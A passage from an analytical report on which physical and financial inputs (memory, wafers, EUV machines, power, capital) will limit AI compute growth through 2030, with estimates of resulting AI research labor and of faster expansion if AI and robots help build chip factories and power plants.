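| Money | $50 billion | $1.75 trillion | 35 GW |

The industry builds 20 gigawatts. With 10% more memory it would build 22, while 10% more of anything else would add nothing. With 50% more memory it would build only 25, because power would then run short.

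In practice, the proportions can change somewhat. If designers used a third less memory per gigawatt, the same DRAM would also be enough for 25 gigawatts, though each chip would produce fewer tokens. Money can replace some other inputs, as when a developer pays for on-site generators instead of waiting for the grid. A simple formula for partial substitution is

output = 2 / (1/m + 1/r)

where m is the supply of memory and r the supply of everything else, both equal to 1 when they are in balance. If memory halves, output falls by a third instead of a half. If memory doubles, output rises by a third, whereas with fixed proportions it wouldn't rise at all.

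Which input binds first depends on how much of each is spare now, as well as how fast each is growing. A course page from Stanford lists annual growth of 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy capacity, and names energy as the bottleneck. But if there were twice as much power as the chips needed, the surplus would last ln 2 / ln(1.45/1.15), or about three years, at those rates. The 15% also seems to be growth in power for all data centers. AI's share of that power is rising, so its power supply would be growing faster than 15%.

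### Why the order depends on the time allowed

Within one year, companies can use only the factories and powered sites that already exist or are nearly finished, so extra money mostly determines who gets the chips. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more TPUs in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026.

Over a three-year horizon, new fabs and grid connections matter most. A data center is quicker to build than either, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. Lead times for power equipment vary widely. Nieboer says in *The Goal* that piston engines and fuel cells often take 18 to 24 months, while a large combined-cycle plant can take up to 80. Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China* cites a finding by the research firm Sightline Climate that waits for large transformers in the United States had grown from 24–30 months before 2020 to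 as long as five years.

Over five years or more, companies can build almost any fab or power plant if they start now. The limits then are the supply of EUV machines and turbines, and investors' willingness to fund projects that will earn nothing for years.

### Signs of a binding input

The price of a binding input should rise, because a little more of it lets buyers use everything else they have. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, and Micron's margins rose with them. But some suppliers choose to charge less than buyers would pay. Patel said in early 2026 that TSMC wasn't raising prices, and that ASML had never raised them by more than its machines had improved. Steady prices at these two companies therefore don't mean that wafers or EUV machines are plentiful.

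Suppliers that hold prices down have to ration. Nvidia secured much of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by committing earlier than Google and Amazon to orders it couldn't cancel. Queues without such commitments are weaker evidence of a shortage. TechRadar reports that applications for grid connections in Britain rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, mostly for data centers, and many of the requests are probably inflated. Even a deposit may not prove that a project is serious. Nieboer describes a Texas scheme that charged $50,000 per megawatt and kept 80% if the customer withdrew. The full deposit for a one-gigawatt data center would be $50 million, or 0.1% of the cost of building it.

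The most direct sign of which input binds first is an idle stock of the others. Chips piling up in warehouses suggest a power shortage, and finished data centers standing empty suggest a chip shortage. Nieboer says he has seen no stranded GPUs and concludes that chips are the tighter limit. This is useful evidence, but a shortage of sites may not leave chips idle, because buyers can delay chip orders when a site is late. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast for this reason.

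Nieboer's other test is that if power were the limit, operators should replace old GPUs with new ones that produce more tokens per watt. Instead, customers are renewing contracts for old GPUs at higher rates. But the rent for a GPU includes its place in a powered building, so rents could rise when either chips or power are short. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of GPUs rose roughly 30% in 2026, which shows that computing is scarce, but either shortage could explain that too. Early retirement of working GPUs would be clearer evidence of a power shortage.

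### Shortages since 2023

| Period | Tightest inputs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Packaging | AI chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's output while it was expanding rapidly |
| Rest of 2025 | HBM for making chips; power and buildings for installing them | HBM sold out; data centers opened late |
| Early 2026 | Memory and 3 nm wafers | Memory prices jumped; TSMC turned down orders |
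| Late 2026 | Memory, wafers and packaging; power at many sites | Makers sold out for 2027; local delays to data centers |

Accounts differ on which input was the main constraint in 2025. Epoch AI's data on chip components suggest it was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel says the shortage moved from packaging to power and data centers, then back to chips. Both can be right, because HBM limited how many chips the industry could make, while power and buildings limited how soon operators could switch them on.

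A company's view therefore depends on its place in the supply chain. In December 2025, C. C. Leung, vice chairman of the Taiwanese server assembler Quanta, called electricity the most serious constraint, ahead of memory, according to Lee's *Quanta warns power shortages may stall next server growth wave*. Around the same time, Patel says, Google couldn't get enough TPUs to fill its data centers and had to install many Nvidia GPUs instead. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called memory a "choke point" that was holding back research as well as new products, according to the Bulgarian site Money.bg.

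Money was briefly the limit for OpenAI. Patel says that for about four months in 2025, suppliers refused to sign new deals with the company because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised more funds. Other customers were still buying, so the episode probably affected who got the chips more than how many the industry made.

By late 2026, more warnings had appeared that a lack of power would delay the use of chips. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in October that Morgan Stanley saw data center power shortages starting to affect chip suppliers, with small suppliers more exposed than Nvidia or Broadcom. Chips were also still in short supply. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying demand was growing faster than supply.

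### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the computation used to train the largest AI models could keep growing 4x a year through 2030. For each of four possible limits, it conservatively estimated the supply and calculated the largest training run the supply would allow.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power, using several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
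| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The study concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It expected power to bind first, followed by chip production. In its middle estimates, power would limit a run to nearly 3 × 10^29 operations, and the chip supply would limit it to 9 × 10^29. The power limit is based on the roughly 8 gigawatts that the best-supplied company could use. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 6 gigawatts.

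To estimate the power available, the researchers started with about 40 gigawatts of US data center capacity. At 15% annual growth, it would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030. They expected ordinary data centers to need 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. Since AI had about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, this meant a tenfold increase, which they put at 47% a year. They also expected computation per watt to improve 1.28x a year. Together these rates give

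1.47 × 1.28 ≈ 1.88x a year

for AI computing as a whole. Training runs could grow faster because each would use a larger share of the total power, last longer and use less precise arithmetic. The largest run in the study's starting data used about 1% of AI's power, and the study allowed for 26% in 2030.

The 47% figure is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers.

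| Growth of all US data center capacity | Left for AI in 2030 | Growth of AI power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 11 GW | 1.24x a year |
| 15% a year | 30 GW | 1.47x a year |
| 20% a year | 59 GW | 1.64x a year |

AI's power supply has grown faster than the study expected. The study's rate of 1.47x a year would have turned 3 gigawatts into 6.5 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated a worldwide total of 30 gigawatts for that date, including cooling and chips that owners hadn't yet installed. If 50–70% of that total was in the United States and a fifth of the chips there weren't running yet, American sites had 9 to 12 gigawatts of IT capacity. On those assumptions, capacity grew 1.7x to 2x a year.

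The world's stock of AI compute also grew faster than the 1.88x implied for the United States. It tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. Better chips don't explain the difference, because arithmetic per watt improved by less than 1.28x a year between the H100 and the B300.

The error arose mainly because the study assumed power supply wouldn't exceed the forecasts of utilities and independent analysts. The researchers called this assumption conservative and noted that companies could build more plants if they planned three to five years ahead. Developers turned to on-site generation sooner than that.

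The study was more accurate about chips. It identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than wafers, as the immediate limits on production, and both did hold back chip output through 2025. Its forecast that power would be the tighter limit by 2030 could still prove right.

Epoch AI has since become less worried about power, though not consistently. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes another Epoch AI study, which projected enough chips and capital but possibly too little power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, found no single input likely to stop growth before 2030 and projected that installed computing would grow 2.3x a year. That December, Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck than people think.

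### The case for chips

Patel expects memory and cleanrooms to be the limits through 2027, and EUV machines from 2028 or 2029. He argues mainly that chip factories take longer to build than power supplies and have fewer substitutes. He counts more than 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment, while ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. SK hynix's forecast of a memory shortage through 2030 supports him. So does a statement by Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who said in September 2026 that the shortage would be worse in 2027, according to La Opinión's *La inteligencia artificial se quedó sin fábrica*.

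Nieboer agrees that chips are the tighter limit now. He estimates that makers of fuel cells, engines and aircraft-derived turbines can supply about 25 gigawatts a year, while data centers add only about 7.5. That surplus depends on how he counts data centers, and the 26 gigawatts of new US connections that Patel's estimate implies for 2026 would eliminate it.

Patel thinks energy won't be a major bottleneck in a couple of years, but Nieboer expects the chip shortage to ease as factories expand, while delivering power to the right site on time gets harder. Land prices fit Nieboer's view. He says raw land costs about $75,000 an acre, while land with a working power supply costs $1.67 million an acre. He also says only 5% of the parcels that enter the approval process end up with a working power supply.

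### The case for power

DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (June 2026) argues that there is enough electricity but that it may not reach data centers on time. Delays in the US support this. Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts of US data centers to open in 2026, but in April developers were building only about a third of that. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data center connections. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Oracle gave legal notice to protect itself against the delay or cancellation of a large project in New Mexico after state regulators blocked its gas pipeline. The Week also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term.

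Canceled plans are weaker evidence than idle chips, because many of the projects might never have found customers. If the United States received enough chips for 20 gigawatts in 2026 but opened only 6 gigawatts of data centers, more than two thirds of the chips could not be installed. No one has reported that many idle chips. Sightline probably counts fewer sites than Patel does, or many of the delays were short.

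The power supply may also expand faster than people expect. In 2025, Anthropic said the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and called this a significant challenge. If about 15 gigawatts of sites existed at the end of 2025 and Patel's 26 gigawatts followed in 2026, the industry would have about 41 gigawatts by the end of that year.

### The case for money

Skeptics of AI's returns expect lenders and shareholders to stop funding AI before chip factories or power plants reach their limits. In November 2026, Sam Altman warned that several chipmakers were each planning production around huge orders they expected from the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Fakti.bg also describes strain among companies that rent out GPUs. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, and the net debt of IREN, a smaller competitor, rose from $216 million to $4.43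 billion.

According to Epoch AI's article on frontier labs, the leading labs have been quadrupling their computing power each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Once they have most of that supply, keeping up the pace would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

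A shortage of money can appear much faster than a shortage of machines, because it depends on what investors expect. It would affect weaker borrowers first. In late 2026, the largest buyers could still borrow cheaply and were waiting for parts and buildings, so money wasn't yet the main limit on the industry as a whole.

### Comparing the limits by year and region

The next table compares how much new IT capacity each input could support. It starts from 25 gigawatts added worldwide in 2026 and applies the growth ranges estimated earlier for wafers, HBM and capital spending. The HBM range is extended to 2030. Each gigawatt is assumed to need a constant amount of memory, wafers and capital. The EUV row assumes AI gets half the machines, running at 75 to 112.5 wafers an hour. The power row repeats the earlier estimate for new plants and spare grid capacity.

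| Input | New capacity in 2028 | New capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 26–45 GW | 35–65 GW |
| HBM | 42–81 GW | 71–262 GW |
| Money | 42–56 GW | 71–127 GW |
| Leading-edge wafers | 44–68 GW | 68–152 GW |
| EUV machines | 61–91 GW | 92–138 GW |

Memory and wafers are likely to remain the main limits through 2027, since most new fabs will add little before 2028. After that, power looks like the tightest limit, which supports Nieboer's ordering over Patel's. EUV machines would bind first only if the supplies of power and money grew much faster than estimated here, or if AI got far fewer than half the machines.

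The power estimate is also the easiest to change with money. It assumes that AI gets at most 40% of the world's gas turbines in 2028. If AI companies outbid other customers and took 60%, the upper figure would rise from 45 to about 56 gigawatts, the same as the upper figure for money. Patel's order is therefore possible, but only if AI companies take far more of the world's power equipment than they do now.

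Which input binds first also differs by region. A chip shortage affects buyers everywhere, but a power shortage is often local, and a company can send its chips to a site that has electricity. For example, an operator in Ohio may be waiting for a grid connection while Google is waiting for TPUs.

In China, chips bind first. Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology, toured the country's AI centers and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". But a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

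## Annual growth of research labor under each limit

If software does not improve and power becomes the tightest limit, AI research labor will grow about 1.6x to 1.9x a year through 2030. This estimate adds each year's new capacity to the existing stock and allows for better chips.

### From 30 gigawatts to 461

The example is not a forecast. It starts with 30 gigawatts of AI capacity, roughly the world total at the start of 2026. Annual additions rise from 20 gigawatts in the first year to 200 in the fifth, growing about 1.8x a year. The 200 gigawatts is Patel's ceiling on chip production. From the sixth year, additions grow only 16% a year, about as fast as the fleet of EUV machines.

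The last column assumes that each year's chips do 1.28x as much computation per watt as the previous year's. It also assumes that the starting stock had been doubling every year, so its average chip does 64% as much computation per watt as the chips added in the first year.

| Year | Added | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock | Growth of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 GW | 50 GW | 1.67x | 2.0x |
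| 2 | 36 GW | 86 GW | 1.72x | 2.2x |
| 3 | 63 GW | 149 GW | 1.73x | 2.2x |
| 4 | 112 GW | 261 GW | 1.75x | 2.2x |
| 5 | 200 GW | 461 GW | 1.77x | 2.3x |
| 6 | 232 GW | 693 GW | 1.50x | 1.8x |
| 7 | 269 GW | 962 GW | 1.39x | 1.7x |
| 8 | 312 GW | 1,274 GW | 1.32x | 1.6x |

Over the first five years, the stock grows about 1.7x a year and computing power about 2.2x. If software and the share of compute used for research stay fixed, research labor grows at the same rate as computing power, reaching about 10 times its starting level after three years and about 50 times after five.

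Growth then falls toward 1.16 × 1.28, or about 1.5x a year. Research labor takes just over six years to reach 100x and about 11 years to reach 1,000x. At a steady 2.2x a year, it would reach 1,000x in under nine years.

### Why recent growth has been faster

The world's AI compute tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.0x in the first year of the example. The example's growth is lower partly because it uses 20 gigawatts, Patel's figure for the United States alone. If the world added 30 gigawatts in the first year, the upper end of his worldwide range, compute would grow 2.6x.

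The stock of chips was also much smaller in 2025. That year's new chips had about twice the computing power of all previously sold chips combined, so the stock would have grown fast for a while even if sales had stayed constant.

The rest comes from spending and shifts in supply. Josh You of Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending about 70% a year, while chips have become about 30% more cost-effective annually. Together, these rates imply that the computing power added each year grows about 2.2x annually (1.7 × 1.3). AI companies also spent a larger share of their budgets on chips and made a one-time gain by taking wafers and memory from other customers.

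### The limits compared

The next table applies the same method to each input, starting in late 2026. Since compute had recently grown 2.6x in a year, it assumes that the latest year's chips make up about 60% of the stock (1 − 1/2.6 ≈ 0.6). If F is the yearly growth factor of new computing power, research labor after n years, relative to the start, is

1 + 0.6 × (F + F² + … + Fⁿ)

F is the growth in the yearly supply of the input multiplied by the improvement in hardware. In the high case for power, for example, additions grow 1.27x a year and computation per watt 1.4x, so F is about 1.78. After four years, research labor is

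1 + 0.6 × (1.78 + 3.16 + 5.62 + 9.99) ≈ 13.3 times its starting level

or 1.9x a year.

The hardware column gives the improvement in computation per watt for wafers, EUV machines and power, in bandwidth per bit for HBM, and in computing power per dollar for capital. These ranges are close to past rates of improvement. Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5x a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year. Performance per watt and per dollar therefore each grew about 1.25x a year.

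| Limit | Yearly supply | Installed stock | Better hardware | Research labor, software fixed | Years to 10x | Years to 100x | Years to 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.1x–1.3x | 1.3x–1.5x | 1.28x–1.4x | 1.6x–1.9x | 3.5–5 | 7.5–12 | 11–19 |
| Capital | 1.3x–1.5x | 1.5x–1.6x | 1.14x–1.4x | 1.7x–2.2x | 3–4.5 | 6–10 | 9–16 |
| HBM | 1.3x–1.8x | 1.5x–1.8x | 1.17x–1.31x | 1.7x–2.4x | 2.6–4.3 | 5–10 | 8–15 |
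| Leading-edge wafers | 1.3x–1.6x | 1.5x–1.7x | 1.28x–1.4x | 1.8x–2.3x | 2.7–3.8 | 6–9 | 9–14 |
| EUV machines | 1.4x–1.5x | 1.5x–1.6x | 1.28x–1.4x | 1.9x–2.2x | 3–3.5 | 6–8 | 10–14 |

The growth rates are averages from late 2026 to the end of 2030. Research labor grows a little more slowly than the product of the stock and hardware columns implies, because hardware improvements apply only to new chips.

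Growth at any time depends only on the tightest limit, which is probably memory and wafers through 2027 and power after that. The table starts every input at 25 gigawatts a year, so it leaves out any current spare power that could allow faster growth at first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and argues that financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle for the leading labs, which supports treating capital as a looser limit than power.

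Small differences in annual growth between rows compound. After four years, the power limit would allow 7 to 13 times as much research labor as in late 2026, while the capital limit would allow 8 to 22 times as much.

The years to 1,000x are the least reliable figures, because they extend the growth rates well beyond 2030. The EUV row includes slower growth in the number of machines after 2030, but the HBM row includes no similar slowdown, even though HBM can't keep growing 1.8x a year once it takes up most of the world's DRAM wafers. Chip retirements matter less in the near term. If owners retired 10% of their old chips each year, growth under the power limit would fall by only about 0.05x.

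### How much room the labs have left

An individual AI lab can grow faster than the world's stock of chips by renting a larger share of it. By You's estimate, OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, image and audio models, smaller developers and open models.

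Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives estimates in H100-equivalents for three of these labs at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 5.7x |

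The OpenAI estimate is the strongest. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI converted it into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million for 2025, almost the same. The Anthropic estimate for 2025 depends mainly on a leaked memo from its competitor OpenAI. The DeepMind estimate requires a guess about how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

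Meta Superintelligence Labs had about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, which brings the total for the five labs to about 6.2 million. If new chips take one quarter to install, 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide and the labs had 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, 12 million were running and the labs had 51%.

You's example shows how quickly the remaining room could disappear. If the top two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

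The labs' share of the world's compute can't rise for as long if all five grow this fast. Starting from a share p, they would have all of it after ln(1/p) / ln(4/3) years. That is 3.3 years from a share of 38% and 2.3 years from 51%, so the gain would end between early 2028 and early 2029. In practice it would end earlier, because the labs can't take every chip from other users. If the world's compute grew only 1.8x a year while the labs kept quadrupling theirs, they would reach the limit in about a year.

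The labs' compute could then grow only as fast as the world's. For a lab used to 4x growth, that would be a sharp slowdown even if chip production didn't fall. This slowdown hadn't happened by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, both much faster than the capital spending of the large cloud companies.

### The share of compute used for research

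Moving a chip from one company to another doesn't increase the world's computing power. It increases research labor only if the new user spends more of the chip's time on research. In the formula for N, that raises the research share s and leaves the installed compute C unchanged.

The research share may be rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, usage would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth will have to slow soon.

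Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives a reason to expect a low ceiling. It guesses that AI labs use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. A lab that wanted to run many AI researchers would have to take compute from one of these uses, but AI research depends heavily on experiments. The article quotes a Gemini researcher who thought ten times as much compute would make the program about five times faster. It concludes that if an AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the lab should run no copies of it.

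That conclusion is too strong for agents that write code, find errors and analyze results, which can help a lab get more from each experiment. The rapid growth in OpenAI's own use of these agents suggests that the company finds them worth the compute. But they compete with experiments for compute, which limits how far the research share can rise. An increase from 2% to 10% of all compute over five years would add a factor of 1.38x a year for those five years only.

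### How fast software improves

Software can raise research labor much faster than new hardware can. Patel says that an H100 can produce more tokens per second with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, although GPT-5.4 is a far better model. It uses fewer of its parameters for each token.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by more than 10x between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3x a year. Epoch AI also reports that inference costs fall by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance. The fastest declines probably overstate the gain for research work.

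These estimates apply directly to inference, unlike the often-quoted 3x a year for better training algorithms, which measures how much less computation developers need each year to train a model of a given ability.

Price declines also include changes that aren't due to software. The 10x a year in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is based partly on a 500-fold fall in price between a GPT-3.5 model with 175 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, which has 22 times fewer. The remaining factor of about 23 comes from better hardware, more efficient serving and lower profit margins. The table of limits already includes better hardware, so multiplying its figures by the full fall in price would count hardware twice. If hardware accounts for 1.3x of a 9x annual fall in price, everything else accounts for about 7x.

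A footnote in the same paper gives a reason to expect a smaller gain. Developers get the best model for a given training budget by scaling its parameters and training data in equal proportion. A model with half the parameters therefore needs half the data, and training it takes a quarter of the computation. By this reasoning, doubling inference efficiency takes four times as much effective training compute, so 10x annual growth in effective training compute raises inference efficiency by only √10, or about 3.2x, a year.

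The paper also cites an experiment with a simple board game, in which training a model with ten times more computation let it play equally well with about 15 times less computation during play. That supports a gain of 10x a year or more. But a language model that does research is very different from a program that plays a board game, so 3x to 10x is a reasonable range. Even 3x exceeds the growth in research labor under every physical limit.

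A chip shortage would also slow gains in inference efficiency. If training compute grew only 1.8x a year while training algorithms kept improving 3x a year, effective training compute would grow 5.4x a year. Inference efficiency would then improve by between 2.3x (the square root of 5.4) and 5.4x a year.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

The cost of a research task depends on more than the price of a token:

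cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Tokens per attempt have been rising with the use of reasoning models and agents. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, puts agent tasks at 20 to 100 turns each.

The computation a task requires can grow faster than its length. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model reprocesses the whole context each turn. Over 20 turns, it processes 210,000 tokens (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000). Over 100 turns, it processes about 5 million, or 24 times as many. If the operator keeps the KV cache between turns, the longer task requires processing only five times as many tokens, though later tokens still take more computation because the cache grows.

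If the price per token falls 10x in a year while the typical task grows to use five times as many tokens, the cost per task falls by half. Under the power limit, the number of finished tasks would then grow 3.2x to 3.8x a year, compared with 16x to 19x if tasks stayed the same length.

The success rate matters just as much. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had given GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. If a quarter of attempts succeed, each finished task takes four attempts on average, and somebody has to find the one that worked. Raising the success rate to 50% halves the cost per finished task if each attempt costs the same, so a better model can lower that cost even if its tokens are more expensive.

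Counting finished tasks understates progress when the tasks become harder. An agent that uses five times as many tokens may be doing work that no earlier model could do with any number of tokens. Research labor, measured in researcher-equivalents, then grows at a rate between the growth in tasks and the growth in tokens, depending on how much longer the harder tasks would take a person.

### How the growth rates change

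The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Each software row multiplies growth under the power limit by a constant yearly gain.

| Assumptions | Growth of research labor | Years to 10x | Years to 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power limit, software fixed | 1.6x–1.9x | 3.5–5 | 11–19 |
| Twice as much new power in 2030, so capital is the limit | 1.7x–2.2x | 3–4.5 | 9–16 |
| Software gains 10x, tasks take 5x as many tokens | 3.2x–3.8x | 1.7–2 | 5–6 |
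| Software gains 3x, tasks unchanged | 4.8x–5.7x | 1.3–1.5 | 4–4.4 |
| Software gains 10x, tasks unchanged | 16x–19x | 0.8 | 2.3–2.5 |

Doubling the new power supply makes little difference to growth, because capital and memory would soon limit it instead. Software makes a much larger difference, but it is the most uncertain factor, and nobody has measured it for research work.

Physical limits still matter when software improves quickly. With a software gain of 3x a year, raising the growth of compute from 1.6x to 2.5x a year would shorten the time to a thousandfold increase in research labor from 4.4 years to 3.4.

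These limits matter even more over a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a cautious projection in which training compute and inference compute each grow 10,000x in ten years and training algorithms improve 1,000x. Together, these would increase AI research effort 100-billion-fold, or about 12.6x a year. Under the power limit, compute would grow only about 60x to 430x in that time. If training and inference compute both grew by that much and algorithms still improved 1,000x, research effort would grow about 4.5x to 6.7x a year.

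## Faster expansion if AI and robots help build the inputs

The growth rates so far are based on people designing chips and building fabs and power plants at roughly today's speed. If AI systems took over some of the design work and robots did some of the building, research labor would help expand the supply of its own inputs.

### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of the research organization Forethought distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own progress. Their percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

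| Feedback loop | What it increases | Main delay | Room for improvement | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes better AI software | Work per chip | About 3 months, to train a new model | 10 trillion-fold | 50% |
| AI designs better chips | Computing per wafer, watt and dollar | Many months, to make the new chips | 1 million-fold | 65% |
| AI and robots build more chip factories | Number of chips | Years, to build the fabs | 100,000-fold | 80% |

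The software loop would probably start first, because AI labs can collect data on their own programmers and test new code quickly. It raises e, the work done per unit of compute, without new wafers or power plants. Whether it accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a simple model where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes

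2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 for r, at which each doubling would take 11% less time than the last. But the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last. The model also leaves out experiments, which need chips too.

Better chip designs would ease the limits on wafers, power and capital together. Davidson and colleagues say fabs can start making a new design within weeks, but new chips matter only once many have been made. If the stock of chips doubles every year, it takes 12 months to make as many as already exist. If it grows 1.5x a year, it takes about 20 months. A shortage of wafers or power therefore also slows the spread of better designs.

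If AI doubled the pace of hardware progress, computation per watt would grow 1.6x to 2x a year instead of 1.28x to 1.4x. Over four years, research labor under the power limit would then grow 1.9x to 2.5x a year instead of 1.6x to 1.9x.

The evidence for such a speedup is indirect. Davidson and colleagues rely on the history of human research rather than on measurements of what AI adds to chip design or to running a fab. In that history, doubling all spending on hardware R&D yielded roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. But the history also includes physical experiments and new machines, which AI can't replace by thinking faster, and Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller return when only the thinking increases.

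Even modest help from AI and robots inside a fab would be useful. In the earlier yield example, cutting defect density by a tenth would give 9% more flawless dies from the same wafers.

### How fast machines could build more machines

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) extends the third loop from chip factories to the whole economy. Today, extra machines are of little use without workers to run them. If robots could do all physical work, factories could make the machines and robots for more factories, and the economy could grow as fast as its equipment could reproduce itself.

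Before that, they expect AI to direct human workers, using cameras and sensors to advise each worker and coordinate whole sites. They estimate this could raise physical output about tenfold by doubling each worker's productivity, tripling output through better management and doubling the number of people in manual jobs. This is a one-time gain, and the estimate for management is especially uncertain because the best firms may also have better equipment. But even doubling output per worker would ease the shortage of electricians and builders without any robots.

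Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of a robot economy in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value had gone into more buildings and equipment, their capital would have doubled in

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

They shorten this to about a year because automated factories could run day and night and AI could manage them better.

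The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock at twice the pace of an average worker would do the work of six people who each earn $40,000, so it would earn back its cost in five months. However, a growing robot population would also need new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. Including this expense raises the estimate to one to two years, though savings on human planning and design could bring it back down to about one year.

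The two authors call their work a rough research note, and its appendix ends with a doubling time of "a few years" rather than one year.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar answer with better data. He uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it holds. From these, he calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest if it reinvested everything it made. With robots in place of workers and no new technology, output would double in about a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

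That is the speed of an economy already organized for growth, with far more heavy industry than today's. Binder finds that total production would take several years to double if growth started from the present economy. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

The next table converts these doubling times into growth of research labor. It assumes that AI computing capacity grows as fast as physical capital, that hardware keeps improving 1.28x to 1.4x a year, and that software is fixed.

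| Doubling time of physical capital | Growth per year | Growth of research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.19x | 1.5x–1.7x |
| 2 years | 1.41x | 1.8x–2x |
| 1 year | 2x | 2.6x–2.8x |

Doubling the electricity supply in four years would require far faster growth than the recent US rate of about 2% a year. But it wouldn't make research labor grow faster than the baseline estimate for the power limit, in which AI takes a rising share of a slowly growing supply. An industrial explosion would matter most once AI's share of electricity could no longer rise.

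### Historical cases and objections

Davidson and Hadshar cite historical cases such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers have doubled about every two years, and Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built in 168 days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a slower rate for solar power over a longer period, with installed capacity growing more than 100,000-fold since 1976, or doubling about every three years. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years.

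These cases show that factories can multiply quickly when demand is strong. They are weaker evidence that a whole economy can grow that fast, because each industry was small enough to draw workers, materials and money from the rest of the economy. AI chip production has grown the same way, by taking wafers and memory from phone production.

Economists who model full automation also expect faster growth. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. On this view, AI researchers without robots could leave the physical limits largely in place.

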